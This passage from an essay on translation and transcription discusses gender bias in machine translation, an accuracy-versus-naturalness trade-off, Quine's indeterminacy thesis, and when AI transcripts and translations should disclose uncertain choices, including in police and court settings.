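Context can also make a definite choice the right one. In one of their Indonesian examples, Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and "dia" (again "he" or "she") wants to be a professional athlete, so "she" is clearly the better translation. The context may also be outside the text. In *VIDA*, Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026) collected 2,500 English captions that they could translate correctly into Chinese only by looking at the picture. Qwen3.5-27B, a model that can process images, resolved every marked ambiguity in 46% of the test captions. A translator should use the picture if it is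 available, and otherwise leave the point open if Chinese allows it.

### Reasonable choices that add up to a distortion

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into languages that mark it. They gave a range of systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, 1,827 sentences that mention people's occupations without indicating their gender. The systems systematically preferred masculine forms, although feminine ones would also have been plausible. *ConGA* (2026) reports the same tendency in two models translating from English.

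Most of these translations are individually acceptable under Gain and colleagues' rule, but together they suggest that men hold most of the jobs, which isn't stated in the Basque sentences. It is hard to know how strongly readers would draw that conclusion, because Spanish also uses the masculine when gender is unknown or mixed. Murillo and colleagues found this use in 60% of the Spanish sentences they adapted for a second test.

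They also compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country. This is a reasonable way to measure bias, but matching the figures wouldn't make a translation more faithful. Suppose women hold 80% of the jobs in some occupation and the source gives no clue. A system that always writes the feminine form will be right 80% of the time. One that picks the feminine form at random 80% of the time will match the statistics but be right less often:

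0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Both systems are guessing from facts about the workforce, and a reader can't tell these guesses from information in the source. Products could instead offer the user both forms.

### A theorem about accuracy and naturalness

The example of the German teacher suggests a general conflict between keeping what the source says and writing as people ordinarily do. As early as 1813, the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher wrote that a translator must move either the reader toward the writer or the writer toward the reader. Nida's two kinds of equivalence draw a similar contrast. Flamich and colleagues expressed this conflict mathematically by adapting a result about restoring damaged images.

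They start with a measure Δ of how much meaning a translation loses, judged against the source, a human reference or both. A system's *accuracy* is its average loss with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better:

accuracy = −E[Δ(source, reference, output)]

*Naturalness* is a property of everything the system writes, taken together. Imagine mixing all its English output with text that people originally wrote in English. The system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell the two apart. Let Q be the distribution of the system's output, which gives the probability of each possible text, and let R be the distribution of ordinary English. Then

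naturalness = −D(Q, R)

where D is a measure of the distance between the two distributions. The best possible score is zero. A system could reach it by ignoring the source and printing random English sentences, so naturalness alone is worth very little.

The trade-off is described by a function:

A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N

Flamich and colleagues prove that A(N), the highest accuracy a system can reach while meeting naturalness requirement N, never rises as N rises. Raising N can only rule out systems, so the best remaining system can't be more accurate than the previous best.

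Second, A(N) is concave if D is convex in its first argument, meaning that mixing the output of two systems never produces a distance greater than the average of their two distances, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two systems translates each text, and each system is the most accurate at its level of naturalness. The combined system has the average of their accuracies and, because D is convex, is at least as natural as their average. So the graph of A(N) never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and each equal step toward perfect naturalness loses at least as much accuracy as the last one did.

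Neither result proves that accuracy and naturalness conflict, because a flat line, which would mean no conflict, also never rises and is concave. The separate argument for a conflict is that the most accurate possible system is perfectly natural only if its output has exactly the same distribution as ordinary English. If R is fixed without reference to the texts being translated, such a match would be a coincidence. Flamich and colleagues call it "exceedingly unlikely in practice".

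### A toy case

Suppose a system translates only short German remarks about teachers. Half say "Lehrer", which we take to mean a male teacher, and half say "Lehrerin", a female teacher. Suppose also that English speakers ordinarily say "male teacher" 1% of the time, "female teacher" 1% of the time, and just "teacher" otherwise.

The system marks the correct gender with probability p. It therefore writes "male teacher" with probability p/2, "female teacher" with probability p/2, and plain "teacher" with probability 1 − p. We can measure the distance from ordinary English by *total variation*, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities. For p of at least 0.02, this is

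½ × [(p/2 − 0.01) + (p/2 − 0.01) + (0.98 − (1 − p))] = p − 0.02

If accuracy is the share of remarks in which the translation keeps the teacher's gender, it equals p.

| p | Remarks that keep the gender | Distance from ordinary English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.98 |

Each gain in accuracy costs exactly as much naturalness. No cleverer system could escape this, because a system at distance t from ordinary English can mark gender at most t more often than ordinary English does. Between the two extremes, A(N) is therefore the straight line 0.02 − N. (A straight line counts as concave.)

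The distance measures how well a critic can tell the system's remarks from ordinary English. Suppose the critic sees one remark, which is equally likely to come from either, and has to guess which. The best guess is right 99% of the time for the system in the bottom row and 50% of the time for the one in the top row.

Translations cannot keep every teacher's gender and also be indistinguishable from ordinary English. If a client instead wants the gender kept at least half the time and a distance from ordinary English of no more than 0.5, both requirements can be met when p is between 0.50 and 0.52. A looser tolerance also reconciled the three readers of the tenant's transcript.

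### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about a system's whole output, and it doesn't imply that any single sentence must be inaccurate or unnatural. Flamich and colleagues note that many translations are both perfectly accurate and fluent. An English speaker might even say "My female teacher is nice", and only the frequency of such sentences distinguishes the system's output from ordinary English.

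The theory also assumes that naturalness doesn't depend on the source language. Flamich and colleagues argue that it would be absurd for natural English to mean one thing in translations from German and another in translations from Japanese. This seems right for grammar and style, but the distance D also picks up differences in subject matter. Translations of Japanese office email will mention people called Tanaka far more often than ordinary English does, and that doesn't make them bad English. The theory lets users choose R, so they could compare the translations with English text on similar subjects. But the more closely the subjects match, the more R depends on the source texts.

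Another gap in the argument is that it assumes a single most accurate system. If a measure of accuracy ignores some losses, many systems may score equally well, and one of them could match ordinary English. In the toy case, suppose a teacher's gender matters to the reader in only 1% of remarks, half of them about women, and that accuracy is measured only on those. The system can mark gender in these remarks and in another 1%, also evenly split between men and women, where it doesn't matter. It then matches ordinary English exactly and loses nothing that counts. How severe the conflict is, and sometimes whether it exists, therefore depends on which losses the user cares about.

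Where the conflict holds, a system cannot score perfectly on both measures. The theorem gives no reason to think that accuracy is undefined, because it assumes a measure of accuracy, and the system that always marks the teacher's gender scores perfectly on it.

### Evidence from real translations

Flamich and colleagues tested the theory on the 2024 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. To estimate the curve for English to German, they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 translations of each sentence. They measured accuracy with existing scorers, including COMET, and naturalness by how predictable the German was to a language model. They picked the best translation of each sentence under many weightings of the two scores. The average scores formed a falling, concave curve, and every system in the competition was below it.

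This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because repeatedly maximizing a weighted sum of two scores always produces a concave curve that never rises, whatever the scores measure. The experiment is more informative about the size of the trade-off, but its estimate is too optimistic, as Flamich and colleagues acknowledge, because they pick the best candidate separately for each sentence.

They also looked at the accuracy and fluency errors that human judges had marked in the competition entries. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but among the strongest, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. An entry from the company Unbabel, with strong accuracy and weaker fluency, came first on the automatic scores but not with the human judges.

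Some of this pattern also follows from logic alone, because if no leading system beats another on both scores, the more accurate of any two must be the less fluent. But one system could have scored highest on both, and for these languages none did. It also matters for users that the weaker systems could improve on both scores at once, so their inaccuracy and clumsy phrasing aren't a necessary tradeoff.

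*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) studies single sentences, which the theorem doesn't cover. It gives three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", with scores out of 25 based on the errors that human judges marked.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
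| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The first uses "gab" ("gave"), which is less exact than "issued". The last uses the right verb, but in a past tense found mostly in formal writing.

For most source sentences in the researchers' WMT data, the translations showed the same trade-off between accuracy and fluency. But when all the sentences were pooled, accuracy and fluency rose together, with a correlation of 0.39, probably because systems translate easy sentences well in both respects and hard ones badly in both. A pattern that reverses like this when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox. The pooled scores hide the trade-off that a translator faces when choosing between versions of the same sentence.

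The trade-off is much weaker in literary translation. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, compared 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. After they controlled for paragraph length, the correlation between fluency and faithfulness was −0.08 for human translators and −0.05 for Google Translate. For a small version of TranslateGemma, a recent Google model, it was 0.01.

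These figures are tiny, and neither measure closely matches what a reader would mean by "fluency" or "faithfulness". The fluency score measured how closely a translation's sentence structure resembled that of English novels from 1800 to 1930, so good modern English could score badly. The faithfulness score came from a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, and Griebel and Underwood suspect that it partly rewards copying the structure of the source. That would produce a negative correlation even if fluent translators kept the meaning equally well.

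The conflict also affects how researchers choose their scoring software. They usually prefer the scorer that ranks systems most like human judges do. If the systems in the comparison differ mainly in accuracy, scorers that are sensitive to accuracy will look best. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's comparisons lean this way. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure the lean as

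β = variance of accuracy ÷ (variance of accuracy + variance of fluency)

where the variances show how widely the systems' scores are spread. If the standard deviation is 3 for accuracy and 1 for fluency, β is 9/10. Shayegh and Kazemi let the user choose β, within limits, and then give some systems more weight than others to reach it. This treats the balance as a matter of purpose, as skopos theory would. A court might want a high value and a publisher of novels a lower one.

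### Quine's rabbit

Everyone in these disputes agrees on what "Lehrerin" means, but not on how to translate it into English. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there is no fact about what any word means. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, summarizes this as the view that there is no single correct way to understand the sentences of another person's language.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the argument. A linguist meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is an owl.

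A second linguist guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part". This fits the evidence as well as "rabbit" does, because an undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is. The first linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words translated as "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the speaker would say yes whichever linguist was right. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this test, but Christopher Hookway replied that a more complicated translation, however odd, can always fit the answers.

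This argument gives little reason to doubt ordinary translation. Both linguists' sentences are true on the same occasions, so a hunter who wants to know whether a rabbit is nearby can use either.

Quine thought his other argument was more serious. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), as EncycloSearch quotes him, he describes differences between translations that "remain unreconciled even at the level of the whole sentence". The argument begins with science, where more than one theory can fit all the possible evidence. Two linguists could agree on how to translate every sentence about observable things and still credit the speaker with different theories of what lies behind them, and the same sentence might be true in one theory and false in the other. Quine also held that the physical facts determine all facts, and that the ones relevant to language are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave.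 If both translations fit those facts, no further fact makes either of them the correct one.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the ordinary problem of having more than one theory that fits the evidence. Rival theories of trees are possible, but we don't conclude from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Once we accept a theory of nature, it settles the facts about trees, but even the whole truth about nature wouldn't settle which translation is correct.

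Whether this reply works depends on Quine's claim that there is nothing more to meaning than behavior. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock attack Quine's conclusion by applying it to the speaker's own language. If Quine is right, there is no fact about whether speakers mean rabbits or rabbit parts when they say "rabbit", yet they seem to know what they mean. That is a good reason to suspect that the argument leaves something out, though it doesn't show what. Robert Kirk objects that Quine's second argument depends on the conclusion of the first, so it can't persuade anyone who rejected the rabbit example.

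Quine's student Donald Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but thought it was mostly harmless. He compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. We can report the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and that doesn't make temperature any less real. But an interpreter has to stick to one scheme, just as we have to avoid mixing the two scales.

In some of Davidson's cases, the choice of interpretation affects whether a statement is true. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can take them to mean green by "blue", or to believe falsely that emeralds are blue. Davidson held that no fact settles which interpretation is right. But a translator has to write one color or the other, so the reader will get either a true statement or a false one.

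The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy comes in degrees, and that the degree is probably not very high. This is plausible because the differences between translations in the rabbit example would not matter to a hunter, and Quine's second argument relies on general claims about theories and gives no worked example of two translations that fit everything a speaker would ever say and still disagree.

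If Quine is right, his conclusion applies to both human and machine translators. A model that has seen only text may have less evidence than a linguist who can point at rabbits, but pictures or more context could reduce that disadvantage. The indeterminacy would remain even with all possible evidence, so it gives us no reason to trust people over machines or to excuse a machine's mistakes. "Owl" is still a bad translation of "gavagai" on either linguist's theory, because the speaker says no when there is only an owl to see.

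Quine thought translation was possible in practice. Translators choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier and treats the speaker as a reasonable person who sees much the same world as they do. If his thesis is right, several translations would be acceptable and no fact would make one of them uniquely correct, so faithful translation could still be a coherent target.

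## Which choices users should be shown, and whether showing them helps

Readers who see only one of several acceptable outputs can't tell which parts were determined by the source and which were chosen. For example, someone reading the French "Il est fatigué" ("He is tired") can't tell that the Turkish original could describe a woman equally well. One proposal is that the makers of transcripts, summaries and translations should disclose such choices instead of claiming to be neutral.

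In *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026) gives this advice to anyone who produces transcripts, including journalists, lawyers and clinicians: "Make your conventions explicit, acknowledge what your system cannot represent". The advice resembles Bucholtz's call for transcribers to state their choices, but Rodriguez Louro is also concerned with software. Autocorrect, for example, changed Rodriguez Louro's "Boorloo", the Nyungar name for Perth, to "Barolo", an Italian wine.

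Other losses are harder to spot. In Wadeye, in Australia's Northern Territory, a long silence can be part of what a person is communicating, but transcription systems tend to replace it with an ellipsis or cut it. A note saying "Pauses not shown" would at least let readers know that there may have been a silence, though it wouldn't restore it.

The candidates for disclosure differ by task.

| Output | Choice | What the user could see | Where |
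|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Style | "Fillers and restarts removed" | Once, at the top |
| Transcript | Dialect changes | "Grammar standardized", with the original wording a click away | Once, at the top |
| Transcript | Doubtful words | "I told [him? them?]", with a link to the audio | At the word |
| Transcript | Speaker labels | "Officer or client" | At the line |
| Summary | Outside knowledge | "Not in the article: the green jacket goes to the Masters winner" | At the claim |
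| Summary | Omissions | "Covers the lease only, not the repairs" | Once, at the top |
| Summary | Source passages | A link from each claim to the words that support it | At the claim, on request |
| Translation | Gender | "Il est fatigué" and "Elle est fatiguée" | At the sentence |
| Translation | Formality | "Uses the informal word for 'you'" | Once, at the top |
| Translation | Unresolved ambiguity | "'His' could refer to Ravi or Mohan" | At the word, if the translation had to pick one |

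Invented text isn't in the table because it isn't a choice. If a summary lists a drug that the patient never took, the developer should fix the summarizer, not offer the drug as an option. Doubtful words are a borderline case, because they have a right answer but the recognizer may be unable to find it.

Source links let readers check a claim, but they help readers catch false statements better than omissions. A housing officer who clicks on "The tenant admits signing a lease" and hears a denial will find the error in seconds. Links wouldn't expose the summary that reported the tenant's denial and left out the admission that followed, because each of its sentences has a passage that supports it. Readers would need the note about omissions, or enough of the surrounding text to see what came next.

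### When a note is worth the reader's time

A system that disclosed everything would bury its output in notes. A simple rule for choosing among them compares the loss that a note could prevent with the attention it takes:

show the choice if p × C > A

Here p is the probability that another reading is right, C is the loss from acting on the wrong one, and A is the demand on the reader's attention. If C and A are both measured in minutes, the two sides are easy to compare.

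Suppose a recognizer writes that a meeting is on Tuesday, but there is a 20% chance that the speaker said "Thursday". Going on the wrong day would waste 50 minutes, and it takes 30 seconds to read a note and replay the word. The expected loss is

0.20 × 50 minutes = 10 minutes

which is twenty times the cost of the note, so the system should show it. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the recognizer has the wrong name for a café, and that a mistake would mean a five-minute walk to the right one. The expected loss is

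0.01 × 5 minutes = 3 seconds

and a 30-second note would cost ten times more than it saved. The break-even probability is A ÷ C, or 1% for the meeting and 10% for the café. So a recognizer can't choose which words to mark from its own uncertainty alone. It also needs some idea of what people will do with them.

*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to asking questions. Its system turns vague descriptions such as "originality" into something a computer can measure, and is meant to ask the user for clarification only when the answer is worth the interruption. Asking in advance can be better than adding a note afterwards if one answer settles many choices. For example, someone who picks a transcription style before the recognizer starts, as Wagner and colleagues' style tags allow, doesn't need a note about every missing "um".

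For several rows of the table, p is instead the chance that the reader will take something from the output that the source doesn't support, or will need a detail that the output has dropped. The definition changes because the outputs in these rows, such as "Il est fatigué" for the Turkish or a clean transcript, aren't wrong.

C should include losses to people other than the reader. The reader of a housing file spends the 30 seconds, but the tenant may lose the home. If an office asks its staff which notes are worthwhile, their answers will probably reflect their own time more than the risk to the tenant.

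How much a note distracts users depends on its form. The speech in Harrington and colleagues' study of CrisperWhisper had 69 unintelligible stretches in about 65 minutes, or roughly one a minute. A pop-up for each would be very annoying. The word "[unclear]" takes less than a second to read, so it would be worth showing even if the expected loss from leaving it out were small.

The simple rule also assumes that a reader who sees the note will always end up with the right reading. In practice the note may not help, or it may persuade the reader to abandon a reading that was right. A fuller version is

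q × p × C > A + h × (1 − p) × C

where q is how much the note raises the reader's chance of correcting a wrong output, and h is the chance that it leads the reader to reject a right one. (This assumes that both mistakes cost the same.) If q is 40% for the meeting, the note saves 4 minutes on average. It is still worth showing unless h is above about 9%. So whether disclosure helps depends on what readers actually do with it, and only experiments can measure that.

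### Highlighting words that may be wrong

Most recognizers can give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a product can use the scores to mark doubtful words. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a recognizer for lectures and interviews, lists three uses for such information. The product can highlight uncertain passages so that an editor doesn't have to read the whole transcript, leave those passages untranscribed, or pass several alternatives to a language model for correction. Leaving them untranscribed may be best when a wrong phrase could end up in a summary or damage someone's reputation.

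Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested highlighting with 36 native speakers of German. Each participant corrected three Whisper transcripts while the recording played and could not replay it. One transcript had no highlighting, one had wavy red underlines on about 4% of its words, and one had them on 13% to 21%. The researchers varied which transcript got which level of highlighting.

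| Highlighting | Average reduction in word error rate | Usefulness (1 = very irritating, 7 = very helpful) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | Not asked |
| About 4% of words | 48% | 4.1 |
| 13% to 21% of words | 45% | 3.3 |

The differences in error reduction are small enough to be due to chance. Of the sixteen people who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they had begun to ignore it.

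The scores were part of the problem. Kuhn and colleagues ran nine recognizers on 90 English recordings and picked the best cutoff for each transcript after they knew which words were wrong. Even so, only about half the marked words were errors, and about half the errors went unmarked. At Whisper's average rates, a transcript with 100 wrong words would have roughly 54 of them marked, along with 58 correct words. A real product would probably do worse, because it has to choose the cutoff without knowing which words are wrong. Marks also can't show words that the recognizer left out, since a missing word has no score. The English transcripts had 7,489 missing words, which the researchers had to exclude.

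In the fuller rule, q counts only the extra corrections that a note produces. The lighter highlighting increased corrections by one percentage point at most. If a note about Tuesday's meeting did no better, it would save

0.01 × 0.20 × 50 minutes = 6 seconds

and wouldn't be worth 30 seconds of anyone's time. That is a long way from the ten minutes that the simple rule promised.

With the lighter highlighting, the odds that someone changed a word were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. But people didn't correct more errors overall, so the underlining may have drawn their attention away from other words that needed correcting. *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors* (Hernandez, Luna and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier dictation study in which shading doubtful words helped people find errors only when the confidence scores were accurate, and people tended to trust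 the shading even when it was wrong.

Kuhn and colleagues' results are good evidence against underlining words for people who edit live captions, but weaker evidence about readers who have to decide how far to trust a finished transcript. Those readers may be able to stop and listen again, and may see "[Tuesday? Thursday?]" instead of an underline that gives no alternative. Kuhn and colleagues think the scores are too unreliable to help with unhurried editing either, but they didn't test this.

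Systems can identify some choices without confidence scores. The Turkish pronoun "o", for example, can mean "he" or "she", so a translation system only has to check whether the context makes the gender clear. False alarms should therefore be less of a problem for gender alternatives than for doubtful words, at least in short texts with little context.

### Offering alternative translations

Google Translate began to offer alternative translations on February 26, 2026. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, Sheets (2026), a product manager at Google, gives the example of "It's raining cats and dogs." Users now see several ways to translate it, with tips on when and why to use each. An "understand" button explains the nuances, and an "ask" button takes follow-up questions, such as how people in a particular country would say it. The features appeared first in the app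 in the United States and India. Sheets gives no figures on how many people use them.

Showing users a choice mainly helps those who are about to say something. They know whether they are writing to a friend or a manager, which the system may not, so they can quickly choose the right tone. But if an app offers a traveler two meanings for a Turkish sign, the traveler may have no way to tell which is right, though it could still be useful to know that there are two.

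An older product suggests that many users won't want to choose. Logovista, an English-to-Japanese translation system, went on sale in Japan in 1992 and was still available in 2012. It used hand-written grammar rules, and a sentence often had around 10³⁵ possible interpretations, so the system had to discard nearly all of them automatically. It also had tools for marking how the parts of a sentence fitted together, or for choosing among Japanese versions of a word or phrase. Wright (2026), in *The Logovista English–Japanese Machine Translation System*, reports that these tools worked but people rarely used them. Users "overwhelmingly preferred fully automatic translation", even when the result was imperfect.

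Wright was the main author of the translation engine and knew the product well, but wrote the account partly from memory, about thirteen years after last working on the product, and gives no usage figures. Using the tools was also demanding, because marking the structure of an English sentence takes time and a good knowledge of English, and many of the Japanese customers presumably bought the software because they found English hard. So Logovista's experience doesn't show that users would ignore a simple choice between "he" and "she".

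It does count against any design that makes people choose before they see a translation. Google's version shows a translation at once and lets users ignore the buttons, so it takes very little attention from most of them. But people who don't suspect a problem have no reason to press "understand".

### Who bears the cost of caption errors

A speech recognizer's mistakes may harm the person who spoke. Rodriguez Louro describes an experiment at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon in which viewers who saw faulty subtitles thought the speaker was less clear and less knowledgeable. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026), which reports the experiment, supports the main claim but complicates the argument about accents.

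Kadoma and colleagues took one-minute clips from four TED Talks in India, in which young men talk about businesses they started. They used AI voices to make two versions of each clip, one with an Indian accent and one with an American accent, keeping the speaker's face and words the same. Each of the 207 American participants heard only one accent, and watched one video with accurate subtitles and another with faulty ones. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, which made the most errors of the seven transcription services they compared, with an average word error rate of 31%.

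| Average rating (1 to 5) | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |

Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's rating by about half a point and the content's rating by slightly less. The viewers could hear the talk the whole time, so many must have noticed the errors.

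The penalty was about the same for both accents, so any unfairness between them would come from how often recognizers make mistakes, not from people judging the same mistakes more harshly. Kadoma and colleagues also conclude this, since many studies have found higher error rates for some accents. But they warn that the accents in their experiment may not have been distinct enough. The "American" voice was Indian-accented speech altered by software, and listeners in an earlier check heard only a small difference. A 2024 study by other researchers had found no effect of subtitle errors on how people judged speakers, though it didn't control for the speakers' appearance.

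Whether disclosure helps depends mainly on whether viewers blame the speaker or the software for faulty subtitles, which the experiment didn't examine. If they blame the speaker, a label such as "Automatic captions, often wrong on names" might shift some of that blame to the software. If faulty subtitles just make a talk tiring to follow, a label would do little, and only better subtitles would help. Kadoma and colleagues also ask whether subtitles that include every "umm" would improve viewers' impressions. Such subtitles would be closer to the recording, but the speaker might not want them.

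### Police transcripts

A wrong word does the most harm in criminal cases. Courts in England and Wales often admit transcripts of police interviews as evidence. In *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023), Lauren Harrington reports that untrained staff usually make these records, which summarize large sections of the interview. Harrington, who also led the study of CrisperWhisper, later told a House of Lords committee in written evidence how transcripts can mislead a court.

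Harrington describes a case in *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts* in which the police thought that the people on a recording were talking about weights of drugs. An independent expert found that they were discussing how much they could lift at the gym. Experts also come across police transcripts that supply words for passages that are too indistinct to transcribe or contain no speech.

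Experts in forensic audio already disclose most of what the table suggests. They start without information about the case, so that it can't influence what they hear, and they write several drafts. Usually at least two people are involved. The final transcript comes with a report that describes the limits of the recording and explains that the transcript is an interpretation and could change with further information. The experts also accept that some passages may be unintelligible.

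A minute of indistinct audio can take an hour or more to transcribe. The rule justifies a great deal of effort when someone's freedom is at stake, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrongful year in prison is an expected loss of nearly nine hours of a person's life.

Speech recognizers can't yet replace experts on poor recordings. On a phone recording from a noisy pub, one recognizer turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj". Harrington sees a possible role for recognizers in clearer recordings, such as police interviews, if a person always checks the result. But people often miss errors when they check transcripts. In an experiment at the University of York, a speaker said "But yeah, no" and the recognizer wrote "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgment. Only 40% of participants corrected the error. In a pilot study by Harrington and colleagues, fewer than half the reviewers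 corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good.

Reviewers also cannot rely on how sure they feel. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) found in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* that listeners' confidence is a poor guide to accuracy once a transcript has suggested words to them.

The same effect makes it risky to show jurors competing transcripts. Harrington advises against it because jurors will tend to hear whichever version they read first, which is often the prosecution's. Judges are susceptible too. Harrington wants independent people to resolve disputes before a trial, though the evidence doesn't include a procedure for this. A question mark after a disputed phrase might not protect jurors, because they would still have read the words before listening.

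So the right disclosure depends on who receives it. A second expert can use a list of possible wordings, preferably after making a fresh transcript. A jury is probably better off with "[unintelligible]" and good headphones, because jurors can't unhear a suggested wording. In the fuller rule, such an alternative has a high h, so showing it can do more harm than good even when p and C are both large.

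Marking a passage as unintelligible isn't neutral either. In the Californian burglary case, the police transcript had "(unintelligible)" where Bucholtz heard the suspect ask for a favor. Someone with no stake in the case should decide both which passages are too unclear to transcribe and what the clear ones contain.

### What the law requires

Utah's law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record made wholly or partly with generative AI. California's *SB 524* goes further. According to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, it has applied since January 1, 2026 to reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It seems not to cover a plain transcript of an interview.

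Under SB 524, a police report must list every AI program the officer used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. According to a California Senate press release, the agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and must identify the footage used to create the report.

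Neither state's notice shows readers which words are doubtful, because the same sentence appears on a report with no mistakes and on one with a reversed denial. Readers who see it on every report will probably stop noticing it, as some of Kuhn and colleagues' participants stopped noticing the underlining.

California's rule about drafts is more useful. If a case goes to trial, the defense may be able to compare the AI's draft with the officer's final version and check both against the footage. Nobody has to read the draft until there is a dispute. Recordings and drafts are good candidates for this kind of disclosure because people seldom need them, but the need is serious when it arises.

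Harrington knew of no national guidance in Britain for police employees who transcribe indistinct recordings. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* tells officers always to check AI output before they use it. It also bars the use of Microsoft's Copilot for work on evidence without specific approval. When the justice minister Sarah Sackman was asked in January 2026 how the courts would find and correct errors in AI transcripts, she described a pilot of automatic transcription across courts and tribunals (Sackman 2026, *Criminal Proceedings*).

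### Too many notes

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it will overwhelm people. Participants in Kuhn and colleagues' study preferred the lighter highlighting to the heavier kind, which they thought marked somewhat too many words. Hernandez and colleagues plan to test pictures as an aid to checking doubtful words, but acknowledge that a reader would have to combine text, sound and an image to make one decision. They will count a picture as a failure if it takes up time without improving the result. Clutter is a particular problem for jurors, because about one in six adults eligible for jury service in the UK has low literacy.

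Systems should be selective to avoid overloading users, and most of the choices in the table don't need a note every time they occur. One line at the top of a transcript can cover hundreds of missing fillers. The product can hide source links and original wording until someone asks for them. A system should mark individual doubtful words, unclear speakers and forced choices such as gender only when they could change what the reader does. A general-purpose recognizer often has no information about what the reader will do. A product made for one job, such as recording rent disputes, can predict this better, and could always mark doubt about names, amounts and the word "not".

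### Who answers for the mistake

Disclosure can also become a way to pass on blame. A company that marks a word as doubtful can say the customer should have checked it, and one that attaches "may contain errors" to everything can say this about any mistake. Under California's law, the officer vouches for the facts, even if the AI wrote most of the sentences. The College of Policing likewise teaches users in its training that they remain accountable for whatever Copilot generates.

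Making someone accountable does not make them good at finding errors. The York experiment shows that people easily miss a reversed meaning even when their only task is to look for mistakes. Correcting the output of AI speech tools can also add to people's workload, according to reports cited by Harrington and colleagues. Some readers, such as a traveler who reads no Turkish, can't check the output at all.

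Developers could reasonably leave users only the decisions that users are better placed to make. The sender of an email knows how formal it should be, and a doctor knows whether the patient takes her tablets "most days" or every day. Neither can be expected to know that a recognizer tends to drop quiet speech or to add "thank you for watching" to silence. The developer can measure such faults and should fix them, or at least report how often they occur. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* allows for this division, since it lists accountability for an AI's performance separately from accountability for the use of its output, and advises that both should be clear.

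### A note is an interpretation too

Writing each note also involves choices. The label "grammar corrected" on the tenant's transcript implies that "ain't never signed nothing" was a mistake, while "dialect removed" implies that the transcriber took something away. A note about omissions can't list everything a summary leaves out without becoming as long as the source, so its writer has to decide which omissions matter. Google Translate's explanations come from Gemini models, which can make mistakes in the explanation as well as in the translation.

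The way a system presents alternatives can also favor one of them. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the French words *sans* ("without"), *sang* ("blood") and *cent* ("a hundred") sound the same, but only blood is easy to draw. If a screen shows a picture only beside *sang*, people may choose that word even when the speaker meant another. The researchers plan to track such cases and, if the pictures do harm, to show them only when every option can have one.

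This objection is not fatal to disclosure, because a note only has to be true and useful; it does not have to make the output neutral. "Fillers removed" is true of the tenant's clean transcript and false of the verbatim one, and anyone with the recording can check. "Standardized to written English" would describe the change to the tenant's grammar without suggesting it was a correction or a loss.

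Not every note needs a second note to explain it. The cost rule applies to notes as well as outputs, and the wording of "Fillers removed" is too unlikely to seriously mislead anyone to justify a second line.
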